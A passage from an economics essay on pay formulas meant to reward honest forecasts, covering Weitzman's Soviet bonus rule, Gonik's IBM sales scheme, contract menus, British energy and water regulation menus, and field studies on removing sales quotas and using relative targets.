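Weitzman's director has no reason to hide anything because next year's tentative target doesn't depend on this year's promise. The Soviet system was supposed to work this way. Planners set the figures for all five years at the start of a five-year plan and did not intend to change them.

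Suppose planners break this rule and raise next year's tentative target by 10 if the director announces 120. The factory can make 120 units in both years, and the director announces 120 in the second year either way:

| First-year announcement | First-year bonus | Second-year bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| 100 | 64 | 70 | 134 |

By forecasting honestly, the director gains 6 this year but loses 10 next year, so the director does better to sandbag. A smaller increase in the tentative target would also make sandbagging the better choice if it lasted. Over the four remaining years of a plan, an increase of just 2 would lose the director 8.

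Planners could make honest forecasts worthwhile again by widening the gaps between the coefficients. With α at 0.3 and γ at 1.7, announcing 100 pays only 56 this year. An honest forecast pays 14 more, which exceeds the 10 it costs. But the factory would lose more when an honest forecast turned out to be wrong, and the gain from moving a unit of output between years would rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

If planners respond to output rather than promises, the director can still avoid a higher target by announcing 100 and making only 100. The formula rewards an honest forecast of what the factory will make, even if the factory could make much more.

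Weitzman recognised this problem and left it out of the model because the mathematics was "very messy". He thought the new system made it less acute, since planners would take longer to act on good results. But the official instructions vaguely allowed for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and Soviet authorities had a history of adjusting incentive schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. An enterprise that expects such adjustments has less reason to earn an unusually large bonus. The problem would also return towards the end of each five-year plan, when planners started work on the next one.

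Directors can also try to influence the tentative target beforehand. Persuading planners to start at 90 instead of 100 raises the factory's bonus by 10, regardless of what it later promises or makes. In the model, planners set the tentative target from their own knowledge. If they instead ask the director what would be reasonable, the director may just understate what the factory can make then, rather than in the later forecast.

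### Whether to let agents revise their targets

*Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (Holmström, 1982) studies this scheme and finds that, if planners commit to the rules, revised targets generally work better than fixed targets that leave the enterprise no choice.

The example suggests one reason. Suppose a factory makes 100 units with ordinary effort. The next unit takes extra effort that the director values at 0.05, and this figure rises by 0.05 with each further unit. If the target is fixed at 100, each extra unit pays the director 0.7, so the director stops at 114 units. If the director can revise the target, each extra unit pays 1, so the factory makes 120, and the planners know to expect the extra units.

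The advantage of a revisable target disappears in some cases. Freixas and colleagues considered a product with a fixed value, such as one that the country can trade at a given world price. Planners then gain nothing from advance notice. If there are also only two kinds of firm, the best scheme with a fixed target does as well as the best scheme with a revisable one. This no longer holds with more kinds of firm, or when planners can use advance notice to look for another supplier.

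Holmström first met the problem after university, as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls visiting the factories to collect data for a computer model that would advise top management on investment. Managers wanted to know which numbers would get their factory enough money for its plans. After some months, Holmström decided that the project was misguided, partly because even well-meaning managers couldn't supply good data and partly because of gaming, which is the only one of these two problems that a formula rewarding honesty helps with.

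Holmström then proposed charging factories for the money they borrowed, at a price set partly by something like a market, but this failed too. After 25 years of research on incentives, he concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very damaging, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

### Versions for contractors and salespeople

Weitzman thought the formula might also suit capitalist companies and government contracts. For example, a government that hires a firm to build an experimental reactor may want to know the cost early because other decisions depend on it. Suppose the tentative cost is $100 million and the tentative fee is $10 million. The firm earns 20 cents for each dollar it promises to save and 14 cents for each dollar it saves beyond its promise, and loses 26 cents for each dollar it spends above its own estimate. If it expects to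 spend $80 million, an honest estimate earns a fee of $14 million. Estimating either $100 million or $60 million would earn $12.8 million.

In 1978, Gonik described a similar scheme for salespeople at IBM's Brazilian operations and reported that it had worked well there. As Chen explains it, salespeople submit a forecast, and the firm pays them according to both the forecast and their sales. As in Weitzman's formula, the firm pays a medium rate for forecast sales and a lower rate for sales above the forecast, and it deducts pay at a higher rate for any shortfall.

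Gonik wanted to pay salespeople for what they sold and for effort in difficult territories, and to learn about the market from them. The firm therefore gives each territory a quota and measures forecasts and sales as percentages of it. Someone who forecasts and sells 48 units against a quota of 40 earns as much as someone who forecasts and sells 120 against a quota of 100, since both are at 120%. This is fair only if the quotas reflect how hard the territories are. A salesperson gains from a low quota just as a Soviet director gains from a low tentative target.

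### Menus of contracts

A firm can also learn what a manager knows by offering a menu of contracts and seeing which one the manager picks. Suppose a region sells 90 units without effort in a poor market and 100 in a good one. Both markets are equally likely, and only the manager knows which one the region has. The manager values the effort needed for the first extra sale at 50 cents, for the second at $1, and so on. Each sale is worth $10 to the firm before it pays the manager, who will leave unless pay minus the cost of effort is at least $300.

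The firm offers two contracts:

- **Low commission:** $327.50 for selling 100 units, plus or minus $5 for each unit above or below that.
- **High commission:** $455 for selling 120 units, plus or minus $10 for each unit above or below that.

After subtracting the cost of effort, they are worth these amounts to the manager:

| | Low commission | High commission |
|---|---|---|
| Poor market | $300 | $250 |
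| Good market | $350 | $350 |

In a poor market, the manager picks the low-commission contract and sells 100. In a good market, the two contracts are equally attractive, so the firm could add a dollar to the high-commission one to make the manager prefer it. The manager then sells 120. The firm can therefore use the manager's choice of contract to decide how much the plant should make.

Gonik's formula gives the manager the same incentive to work in both markets. In this example, its best rate for forecast sales is $7.50, and the manager sells 105 in a poor market and 115 in a good one. The firm's average profit is $702.50, compared with $708.75 from the menu, ignoring the extra dollar. Under the menu, the firm gives up five sales in the poor market to save on pay in the good one. A good market brings 10 extra sales that need no effort, so the manager can always earn more than $300 there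 by acting as if the market were poor, and the firm has to match those earnings. This advantage is worth $75 to the manager at $7.50 a unit but only $50 at $5.

Chen compared Gonik's formula with the menu in 81 numerical examples that also included luck and risk-averse salespeople. Gonik's formula earned the firm an average of 3.97% more than a single straight-line contract, and the menu earned 4.27% more than Gonik's formula. A firm that could see both the market and the salesperson's effort would have earned another 8.82%.

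The choice of examples probably favours the menu. In all of them, the gap between good and poor markets was at least as large as the sales that effort would add under ideal conditions. When the gap is that large, according to Chen's formulas, the best menu pays a flat salary in a poor market and gets no selling effort there. Chen also found that the menu's advantage grows as markets vary more. In the simpler example above, where the gap is half the effect of ideal effort, the menu earns less than 1% more.

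Chen acknowledges that Gonik's formula is easier to use. For each new territory, the company has to set only one new number, the quota. With a menu, it has to set a salary and a commission rate for every possible market condition in every territory. For 50 territories and five market conditions, it would set 500 numbers instead of 50 quotas.

Chen's model also assumes that salespeople already know the market. In the example, a manager who never checks and always takes the low commission makes $300 in a poor market and $350 in a good one. An informed manager makes almost the same, so managers have little reason to spend a day calling customers. Chen, Lai and Xiao (2016), in *Provision of Incentives for Information Acquisition*, found that the ranking can reverse when salespeople have to research the market. With a menu, the incentives to research and to sell can conflict. A contract that pays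 commission and penalises forecast errors can separate them, because the penalty encourages research while the commission encourages selling.

The menu regains some of its advantage if salespeople can renegotiate or leave once they have learned about the market. Even then, Chen and colleagues found that the forecast contract does better when making too much or too little is very costly for the firm, which is also when the firm most needs a good forecast.

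Some salespeople also forecast better than others, which neither Gonik's formula nor Chen's menu takes into account. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* studies a firm that asks salespeople for the probability of each sales level instead of a single number. These probabilities help the firm set its reserve stock, because a region that might sell anywhere from 60 to 180 units needs more than one that will sell between 110 and 130, even if both expect 120. The firm can get salespeople to reveal how precisely they can forecast if, roughly speaking, each type of salesperson always gives forecasts with the same spread and that spread differs between types.

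But under some of these schemes, pay can fall as sales rise. Holmström explains that this can happen even in simpler models, because the best scheme pays for evidence of effort, and higher output isn't always better evidence. The model assumes that salespeople don't see their sales until they have finished working. Someone who could watch the orders come in might stop selling, or hold orders back, once another sale would reduce their pay. If salespeople differ only in how well they forecast, the firm can avoid this with a scheme in which pay always rises with sales.

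## How truth-inducing pay worked in practice

Soviet planners, laboratory researchers, IBM's Brazilian managers and two British regulators have all tried pay formulas meant to make an honest forecast the most profitable one. A trial succeeds if forecasts become more accurate, results improve and the principal keeps the rules fixed. Accuracy alone proves little, because agents can also manipulate results to match their forecasts. Fixed rules matter because an agent who expects changes may sandbag even if the current formula rewards honesty.

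### The Soviet rule of 1965

Before 1965, Soviet enterprises earned large bonuses for exceeding their plans, so they had good reason to ask for small plans. A 1965 reform introduced two bonus rates, a higher one for output within the plan and a lower one for output above it. In 1971, planners added a set deduction for each unit by which output fell short of the plan.

Kushnirsky reports in *Soviet Planning* that enterprises responded by setting even lower targets. He worked at a Soviet planning institute for almost 14 years before emigrating, so the claim deserves some weight, but he gives no figures for it.

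Kushnirsky thinks that managers were partly trying to recover lost bonuses. The reform had cut the rate for output above the plan, so they lowered their plans in order to have more of it. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose a factory makes 120 units, and each one earns 1,000 rubles within the plan or 700 above it:

| Plan | Units above plan | Bonus in rubles |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 120,000 |
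| 100 | 20 | 114,000 |
| 80 | 40 | 108,000 |

Each unit the manager leaves out of the plan costs the factory 300 rubles. Some managers may have misread the rule, but the bonus itself gave them no reason to lower their plans.

Kushnirsky's other explanation, fear of punishment, fits the formula much better. The state penalised enterprises that missed their plans and punished their managers. Suppose output follows the bell curve used earlier, centred on 120 units, and missing the plan by any amount is as bad for the manager as losing 20,000 rubles. Adding a unit to the plan gains 300 rubles if the factory meets the higher plan, but also raises the chance of punishment. The manager does best with a plan of about 101, which the factory will meet in five years out of six. If punishment is as bad as losing 50,000 rubles, the best plan is about 88.

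Fear of punishment explains why plans were low better than it explains why they fell, because managers had feared punishment before 1965 too. The reform may have given them more to lose. If managers who missed the plan lost the bonus for meeting it, a larger bonus meant a larger loss.

It is hard to tell whether results improved. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet account of the reform, reports that profits rose by almost 25% in 1966 at enterprises under the new system. But planners had transferred the most efficient enterprises first, and the reform changed much else, including the main measure of output.

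The rules also changed. In 1967, ministries gained the right to change enterprises' output targets during the year, in coordination with Gosplan, the state planning committee. In 1973, planners brought back compulsory targets for labour productivity, which the reform had left to the enterprises.

In the late 1960s, Gosplan looked for another way to get ambitious plans and began researching ways to measure how demanding a plan was. Kushnirsky takes this as an admission that the bonuses had failed. Researchers proposed formulas such as multiplying labour productivity by the share of capacity in use. More than ten years later, Gosplan was still instructing supervisors to pick one or two existing indicators for each industry. Kushnirsky, whose institute led the research, thought sending inspectors into factories had been more successful.

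### The 1971 scheme and counterplans

The formula that Weitzman analysed asks the enterprise for a single number, but the Soviet version had several. Kushnirsky gives a simplified version, taken from Berliner:

bonus fund = fund in five-year plan + wage bill × (a × extra output growth + b × extra profitability + c × extra productivity growth)

"Extra" means the amount by which the enterprise's annual target exceeds the five-year plan's target for that year. Planners set the weights a, b and c, and later added product quality and missed deliveries.

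When a bonus depends on several measures, an enterprise can raise it without performing better by trading one measure against another. Suppose one point of output growth adds as much to the bonus fund as one point of profitability. A factory that switches to goods made from expensive materials might promise three points more output growth and one point less profitability, and still get a larger fund. Kushnirsky says enterprises favoured such goods when sales revenue was the main indicator, and he expected them to keep offsetting failure on one measure with success on another.

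Planners began counting missed deliveries separately so that factories could not offset them with extra deliveries to other customers. If a factory planned to sell 100 units but delivered 10 too many to some customers and 8 too few to others, it had sold 102 but got credit for only 92. In 1979, this method reduced bonus funds by 128 million rubles but had little effect on deliveries.

Many enterprises also adopted counterplans, in which they proposed targets above the assigned ones. By the official count, 14,000 industrial enterprises had one in 1974 and produced an extra 3.6 billion rubles of goods in nine months, or about 260,000 rubles each. Enterprises often exceeded their plans anyway, so these figures don't show how much the counterplans added. They also don't compare promised output with actual output, so they don't show whether forecasts had become more accurate.

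Planners may not have made much use of the forecasts anyway. In an interview in *Translations on USSR Economic Affairs* (1977), published by the American government translation service JPRS, the trade union leader I. M. Vladychenko admitted that work on a counterplan had often stopped at the enterprise, without settling where the extra materials would come from or who would take the goods. An honest forecast does little for coordination if suppliers are never told about it.

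### The 1977 counterplan rules

Vladychenko was commenting on a new statute, which Gosplan and three other bodies had approved in January 1977. The statute was supposed to bring counterplans into the official planning system, and it made them more rewarding. From 1978, it doubled the usual bonus rate for output that an enterprise promised above the five-year plan. For output beyond the promise, it cut the usual rate by at least 30%. It also doubled the deduction for falling short of the promise if the enterprise still met the five-year plan.

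Suppose the usual rate is 1,000 rubles a unit, the five-year plan requires 100 units, and the factory makes 120:

| Counterplan | Added for the promise | Adjustment afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20,000 | +7,000 | 27,000 |
| 120 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 140 | 80,000 | −40,000 | 40,000 |

Here, a director would lose money by promising too little but not by promising too much. One who was unsure of output would even gain by exaggerating, as long as there was little danger of missing the five-year plan. This assumes that planners doubled the same 1,000 rubles for shortfalls. If they instead doubled a shortfall rate that was already 30% higher, as under the 1971 rules, the total for a counterplan of 140 would be 28,000 rubles. Even then, a director whose likely output followed the usual bell curve would do best to promise about 130.

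If bonuses had decided the matter, enterprises would have rushed to adopt counterplans. Official figures for enterprises in 28 industrial ministries show the opposite:

| Share of enterprises with a counterplan for | 1976 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 35.7% | 9.3% |
| Labour productivity | 14.0% | 4.3% |

The decline suggests that something outside the formula mattered more than the extra bonus. It doesn't prove that the statute discouraged enterprises, because the economy was also slowing.

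Concern about future supplies may well have discouraged factories from offering counterplans. Kushnirsky says that Gosplan based allowances for materials on what enterprises had used the year before, then reduced them. A factory that used its hidden stocks to deliver a counterplan would therefore reveal that it could manage with less, and might struggle to meet even an ordinary plan the next year.

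Enterprises also had little reason to expect the rules to last. The statute covered the years up to 1980, but in 1979 the government changed the main indicators that determined bonuses. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, observed that the leadership was introducing new reforms every five or six years, roughly in step with the five-year plans. A director who revealed spare capacity in 1978 could earn a higher bonus for perhaps two years, but planners could use the information for much longer.

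### Laboratory tests

Truth-inducing pay has done better in experiments. In the decoding experiment described earlier, a pay formula that rewarded honest budgets removed almost all slack. Chow, Cooper and Waller had already found in 1988 that a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack when participants had private information about what they could produce.

In a separate experiment the same year, Waller found that the scheme reduced slack among people indifferent to risk, but not among those who disliked risk. This fits Weitzman's prediction that risk-averse directors announce lower targets.

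Risk matters less when people can predict their own output. Students who decode about 15 items in every round lose little by budgeting for 15, which may be one reason slack in that experiment fell so close to zero. A sales manager whose region might sell anything from 80 to 160 units risks losing much more by forecasting honestly.

Experimenters announce the pay formula at the start, apply it as announced, and don't use one round's budget to set a harder target for the next. Their results are good evidence that people can understand these schemes and respond to them, but not that a company can keep the rules fixed for years. Less slack means only that people budgeted more honestly, not that they produced more.

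### The evidence from companies

The best-known business example is Gonik's scheme at IBM in Brazil, but there is very little evidence that it worked. Chen attributes the claim of success only to Gonik, who proposed and introduced the scheme. Chen's own comparison uses a mathematical model, not IBM's records. It is impossible to tell whether the scheme improved forecasts or sales without data on both from before and after the change, or from a similar group of salespeople on ordinary commission. Business schools have nonetheless taught versions of the story in accounting and marketing courses.

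The PharmaCo trial provides better data, although the company didn't use Gonik's formula. Its bonuses had roughly the same structure, with a small reward for accuracy added to a much larger one for results. Forecasts became more accurate after that, but this was only one trial in one country.

### British energy regulation

The companies that run Britain's electricity and gas networks have no direct competitors, so the energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. To do this, it has to estimate their costs years ahead. A company that expects to spend £100 million therefore has a reason to forecast £120 million and keep part of the difference as profit.

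Since 2004, British energy regulation had included a menu called the Information Quality Incentive, which aimed to remove this temptation. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority, explains the version that Ofgem used for local electricity networks. The company's forecast affected its income in three ways:

- **Spending allowance:** Ofgem gave its own cost estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%.
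- **Share of savings:** The company kept 45% to 65% of anything it saved against the allowance, and bore the same share of any overspending. Lower forecasts earned higher shares.
- **Upfront payment:** Companies with low forecasts got a reward, and those with high forecasts paid a penalty.

Suppose Ofgem estimates that a network should cost £100 million and the company forecasts £110 million. The company's allowance is then £102.5 million. If it spends £100 million, it keeps 55% of the £2.5 million saving, or about £1.4 million, and gets an upfront reward of £0.1 million, for a total of £1.5 million. If it had honestly forecast £100 million, it would have saved nothing against its allowance but received £1.7 million upfront.

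The ruling includes a full table of such payoffs. This part of it shows the company's gain or loss in millions of pounds:

| Forecast | Spends £100m | Spends £110m | Spends £120m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | **1.7** | −4.3 | −10.3 |
| £110m | 1.5 | **−4.1** | −9.6 |
| £120m | 0.7 | −4.3 | **−9.3** |

Each company does best by accurately forecasting what it will spend, and whatever it forecasts, it gains by spending less. But the reward for honesty is small. A company that exaggerates its forecast by £10 million loses only about £0.2 million, while one that cuts its costs by £10 million gains around £6 million.

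### Why companies still forecast too much

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) concluded that the menu had not worked well enough. Over several rounds of regulation, network companies had systematically forecast higher costs than they incurred, although more accurate forecasts would have earned them more. Nearly all the companies wanted to keep the menu and argued that special factors explained the gap.

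Some of the gap may have come from real savings that companies discovered later, since they kept around half of what they saved. The repeated errors are some evidence of padding, but they don't show how much of the gap it caused.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives a more basic reason for dropping the menu. The formula rewards honesty only if the regulator's cost estimate doesn't depend on the company's forecast, and Ofgem decided it could not meet this condition for gas networks or electricity transmission. Even a slight influence can make exaggeration profitable. In the example, if forecasting £110 million leads Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £101 million, the company earns about £2.1 million instead of the £1.7 million it would earn with an honest forecast.

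When Ofgem asked the electricity companies to revise their plans, they reduced their proposed spending by £743 million. In their evidence to the CMA, they said that this led Ofgem to lower its own estimate by £625 million. Ofgem compared companies with one another, so a single company had less influence than the whole group. But these figures suggest that Ofgem's estimate depended heavily on what the companies told it.

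The companies also had to forecast without knowing exactly how Ofgem would reward them, because Ofgem planned to finalise the payoff table only after they had all submitted their plans. Some companies later said the menu would have influenced them more if they had seen the details earlier. Ofgem agreed that companies often misunderstood the scheme, but didn't think publishing the table sooner would solve the other problems.

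After the companies had revised their plans, Ofgem changed how it estimated future input prices and savings from smarter networks, which cut the companies' spending allowances by about £750 million. This left the forecasts of the five remaining company groups 4% to 13% above what Ofgem thought they needed, so none would have earned an upfront reward. Ofgem therefore relaxed the scale, allowing a company to forecast 2.9% above Ofgem's estimate without a penalty. This relaxation was worth £290 million to the companies.

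British Gas appealed, arguing that a reward announced after the forecasts could not improve them and would teach companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to provide good forecasts in future if it changed the terms afterwards and left nobody with a reward. The CMA accepted that Ofgem was entitled to make some adjustment. An equal payment to every company changes what companies believe about the regulator, even though it doesn't change which forecast pays best. Once Ofgem had revised its cost estimates, it was bound to disappoint somebody who had relied on the original rules.

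In place of the menu, Ofgem lets companies keep more of their savings on costs it can estimate confidently by itself, and less of their savings on other costs. It also rewards or penalises their business plans separately. According to *RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, Ofgem proposed the same approach for local electricity networks. Two companies objected that this gives them the weakest incentive to cut costs where costs are most uncertain and good management might save the most.

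It isn't clear that forecasts have improved since. Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that in its latest decision Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, compared with 84% in the previous round. Six of the eight companies still earned rewards for their plans. These figures are inconclusive because a regulator can cut honest requests as well as padded ones, but they offer little sign that companies now ask only for what they need.

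### The water companies' late choice

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, avoided one of these problems in its 2014 review by letting companies choose their final position on the menu after it had published its own cost estimates. By then, no company could raise Ofwat's estimate by exaggerating its costs.

Six companies moved away from the position their business plans had implied. For water supply, Ofwat lists Northumbrian's plan at 98.3% of its cost estimate, but the company later chose 94.0%. Northumbrian may have found new savings in the meantime. It may also have been more willing to admit to low costs once Ofwat could no longer use the admission against it.

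Anglian Water (2015) complained that this timing wasted the menu, because companies revealed their true costs only after the regulator had set its estimates, too late to improve them. Anglian had an interest as a regulated company, but the objection is sound. It preferred an alternative that Ofwat had considered, in which companies would submit a single forecast before seeing the regulator's figures. However, companies that forecast first can influence the regulator's estimates.

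Ofwat did not use a menu in its next review. Oxera's *Ofwat's PR19 methodology* (2018) describes the new cost-sharing rules, which let companies with efficient plans keep a larger share of any savings.

### When an honest forecast is safe

Some trials went better than others because of what agents had at stake outside the pay formula, not because of its coefficients. In the decoding experiment, students had little at stake beyond their pay for the round. The Soviet and British formulas both made sandbagging or padding unprofitable in theory, but agents had more at stake outside the formula than within it. A Soviet director had to think about next year's materials, and a British network company about the regulator's estimate of its costs.

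An honest forecast is safest when the principal gets its target from another source. The principal can still use the forecast to order materials or plan production, which is what Weitzman had in mind. If it has no other source for the target, it can promise not to act on what it learns for a fixed period, but the agent has to believe the promise. The reward also has to be large enough for agents to notice, and they must be able to make an honest mistake without severe consequences. The threat of dismissal for missing a target can outweigh a carefully designed bonus.

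A Soviet experiment showed that a credible promise can lead a plant to reveal surplus workers, even without a formula that rewards honest forecasts. In 1967, the state fixed the total wage fund at the Shchekino chemical plant and let the plant raise wages if it met its plan with fewer workers. The plant shed 853 people in less than two years, which Kushnirsky estimates was about a tenth of the workforce.

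The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the results and extended the experiment to several other enterprises, but it lasted only until the early 1970s. The authorities could find new jobs for the workers of a few plants, but not for a tenth of the country's workforce. Other managers with spare workers could see that the offer was temporary, so they had a strong reason not to reveal how many they had.

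## Remedies that change who sets, checks or uses the number

A truth-inducing pay scheme changes what a manager earns by forecasting honestly, but the manager still supplies the number and head office still bases pay on it. Some companies have instead stopped tying pay to targets, based targets on other people's results, or promised not to raise them. Companies can also get the forecast from someone else or send someone to check the results.

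### Taking targets out of pay

Jensen recommends straight-line pay, which leaves managers with no target to pad or manipulate results around. Companies would keep budgets for planning, but pay could not have a minimum, a cap, a lump sum for reaching the budget or a higher rate for exceptional results. Promotions couldn't depend on meeting the budget either.

The rule against higher rates may seem fussy, but Jensen has an example of what can happen without it. In January 2001, Chrysler began paying its dealers a bonus on each car, at a rate that depended on how much of a monthly target they sold. They got nothing up to 75% of the target, $150 a car from there to 99%, $250 from 100% and $500 above 110%. For a dealer with a target of 100 cars a month, this rewards uneven sales:

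| Cars sold in April | Cars sold in May | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $50,000 |
| 80 | 120 | $72,000 |
| 80 | 112 | $68,000 |

A dealer who delays 20 sales from April to May earns an extra $22,000, and is still $18,000 ahead if eight of those customers buy elsewhere. That April, Chrysler's sales fell by 18%, while the industry's fell by about 10%. Jensen thinks dealers who were missing their targets delayed sales to increase their May sales, but Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion about the scheme. The timing fits Jensen's explanation, though one month of sales isn't enough to establish it.

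Jensen believes that fixing pay could raise productivity by 50% to 100% in places with these problems. He bases this on one machine shop, where Donald Roy worked for almost a year and secretly recorded what he and his colleagues produced. Roy estimated that ending the deliberate slow work there would raise productivity by 33% to 150%. Jensen knew of no good estimate for the wider economy, and there is little reason to expect the same gain in other jobs, such as managing a bank branch.

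A company that drops targets also loses their benefits. Jensen quotes a review by Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies of goal setting and reported positive results in about 90% of them. One survey of real organisations found an average improvement of 16%. If a target raises a region's profit from $1,000 to $1,160, it is worth keeping as long as gaming costs less than $160. Jensen guesses that gaming usually costs more than targets gain, and argues that short experiments miss most of that cost because people need time to work out how to cheat. This is a fair criticism of the studies, but the cost of gaming remains unmeasured.

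Even without money at stake, a goal can lead people to lie. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Schweitzer, Ordonez and Douma that measured how often people close to a goal overstated their performance. They lied 48% of the time when reaching the goal paid and 34.8% when it paid nothing. People in a similar position who were told only to do their best lied 14.8% of the time. A company that stops tying pay to targets but still announces them may therefore remove only part of the problem.

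### Whether anyone would still forecast carefully

Straight-line pay doesn't fully answer Weitzman's objection that planners still need forecasts, because an honest forecast can still be a careless one.

Suppose a good forecast takes the sales manager two days of calls to customers, and the manager could earn $50 in commission by selling instead. In the earlier example, a forecast that is off by 20 units costs the firm $600, whether the plant makes too many or too few. On straight-line pay for sales, the manager loses nothing from a bad guess, so the calls aren't worth making. If the manager also bears 10% of the plant's loss, a bad guess costs the manager $60 and the calls are worthwhile.

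This arrangement recreates Weitzman's formula. The manager earns $10 per sale and loses $3 per unit of forecast error, so each sale above the forecast adds $7 and each sale short of it takes away $13. The amounts $7, $10 and $13 are ten times the coefficients 0.7, 1 and 1.3 in the Soviet example.

So Jensen and Weitzman are closer than they first appear. Pay can rise in a straight line with results and still reward a good forecast, if it depends on profit instead of sales and the profit figure includes the cost of bad forecasts. Jensen's favourite measure is profit after a charge for the capital a unit uses.

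*The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2023) models when a firm should link managers' pay in this way. In the model, pay rises in a straight line with performance and must give managers of different divisions a reason both to gather information and to share it. Headquarters does best to tie each manager's pay to the other division's performance when the divisions' information is highly correlated and not too expensive to gather. In practice, the incentive would be weak in a large company, where a manager with a 0.1% share of company profit would lose only 60 cents from the $600 mistake.

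Some companies have gone further than Jensen recommends and given up budgets. Jensen lists 14 that had done so by the early 2000s or were in the process, mostly in Scandinavia, including IKEA, Volvo Cars and Svenska Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank that stopped budgeting in 1970. A large company can evidently survive without budgets. But Jensen gives no figures on whether these companies' forecasts or profits improved, and a list like this leaves out any firm that tried and went back to budgeting.

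### Removing quotas from a sales force

A quota is a sales target that a salesperson has to reach before earning a bonus or commission. It gives salespeople who have already reached it, or who have no hope of reaching it, a reason to delay orders until the next period. Without a quota, neither group has this reason to delay.

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair persuaded an American contact lens maker to drop its sales quotas. The old plan paid a salary plus commission on quarterly sales above a quota and below a ceiling (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015, *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*). The new plan began at the start of 2009. According to Rigoglioso (2011), revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, and the salespeople liked the change.

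A gain of that size is impressive during a recession, but removing the quota may not explain all of it. The old plan raised quotas after good results, so the change also ended target ratcheting. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) note that Misra and Nair also recommended removing the ceiling and paying people over shorter periods. Misra and Nair told Rigoglioso that dropping quotas might not suit every company.

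Kishore and colleagues persuaded a drug company in an emerging economy to make a smaller change. Until October 2008, its salespeople earned a lump sum for meeting a quarterly quota. After that, they earned commission on everything above a lower quota. The researchers chose the new quotas so that a group that just reached its old quota would earn the same under either plan. They compared 458 sales territories over the 18 months before and after:

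| | Lump-sum bonus | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Groups meeting their quarterly quota | 14% | 60% |
| Sales per person per quarter (disguised units) | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| Visits to doctors per day | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Visits to pharmacies per day | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Sales per person rose by 10%. After adjusting for the month, the territory and the size of the quota, the researchers estimated the effect of the new plan at about 24%. That estimate is uncertain because every territory switched in the same month, which left no comparison group. The country's drug market had also been growing at double-digit rates for years, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

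The evidence on timing is stronger because it compares groups under the same plan. Under the bonus plan, groups that had passed their quota with a month left sold about a third less than usual in that month and about a third more in the next, as we would expect if they were holding orders back. Under the commission plan, groups in the same position sold more in the last month, and their sales did not dip afterward.

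However, salespeople on commission also neglected work that earned them nothing. A visit to a pharmacy could win an order immediately. A visit to a doctor encouraged future prescriptions, but the company couldn't trace those to any one salesperson. On the bonus plan, people who had met their quota raised their visits to doctors from 8 a day to 13, since they had no reason to chase more sales. On commission, they cut doctor visits from 8.5 a day to 6.9. A company that removes a quota therefore needs some other way to get unpaid work done. This company already required a minimum number of doctor visits, and salespeople on commission did little more than meet it.

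Some firms keep quotas but change how often they apply. In *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (2016), a Swedish retail chain replaced monthly quotas with daily ones for some of its staff and kept a control group on the old plan. Sales rose, mainly because weaker salespeople no longer gave up late in the month. However, stronger ones gave up more often early in the month, and staff sold more low-priced items. Daily quotas also make it easier to game the plan by delaying sales to the next quota period, since a customer is more likely to agree to wait until tomorrow than until next month.

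### Setting targets from other branches' results

Under target ratcheting, an extra sale raises the seller's own next target, which discourages the seller from making it. A company can weaken this effect by basing each branch's target on what comparable branches sold. Suppose each of ten branches has a target equal to the average sales of the other nine. If one branch sells nine more units, its own next target stays the same and each of the others' rises by one.

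Regulators use the same idea, which economists call yardstick regulation. Some governments pay every hospital in a group the group's average cost for an operation. If the average is $10,000, a hospital that spends $9,000 keeps $1,000, and one that spends $11,000 loses $1,000. A hospital that cuts its costs barely reduces its own payment, because it is only one of many in the average.

Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, studied 376 branches of a large travel retailer between 2002 and 2006 and found that managers did something similar without a formula. Supervisors based each branch's next target on its own past revenue and on how other branches in the region had done. The next target rose by more if the last one had been low compared with peers' sales, and by less if the branch had beaten a target that was already above peers'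 sales. Branches that already outsold their peers could therefore keep more of the benefit from a good year.

These results describe how supervisors set targets but don't show whether branches stopped holding back sales. IESE Business School's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) goes further and recommends relative targets to avoid the ratchet effect. More direct support comes from the European employment agency described earlier, where managers did not slow down at the end of the year when their targets depended more on similar units.

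Comparing branches stops working if they all hold back together. If all ten could sell 120 units but sell 100, every target stays at 100. Any branch could earn more by selling more, so an agreement to hold back lasts only if managers can talk to each other and notice who has broken it. Ten branch managers who meet every month have plenty of opportunity to talk. In the laboratory experiment that judged groups on their total output, members also held back only when they could communicate.

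It also fails if the branches are too different. Suppose one branch is next to a new university and could sell 130 units, while another is in a shrinking town and could sell 80. If both have a target of 100, the first can relax and the second may give up. One manager at the travel company told the researchers that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice", and that equal demands are fair only where the work, resources and conditions are the same.

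Supervisors can adjust targets for differences between branches, but then every manager has a reason to claim that their branch is special, as Britain's network companies did with Ofgem. Aranda and colleagues cite a study in which supervisors gave easier targets to higher-status store managers, who were more likely to confront them. Targets then depend partly on how well each manager bargains, as they did before.

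### Promises and trust

A company can also keep using a manager's own results but promise not to use them harshly. If managers believe the promise, they no longer need to hide a good year.

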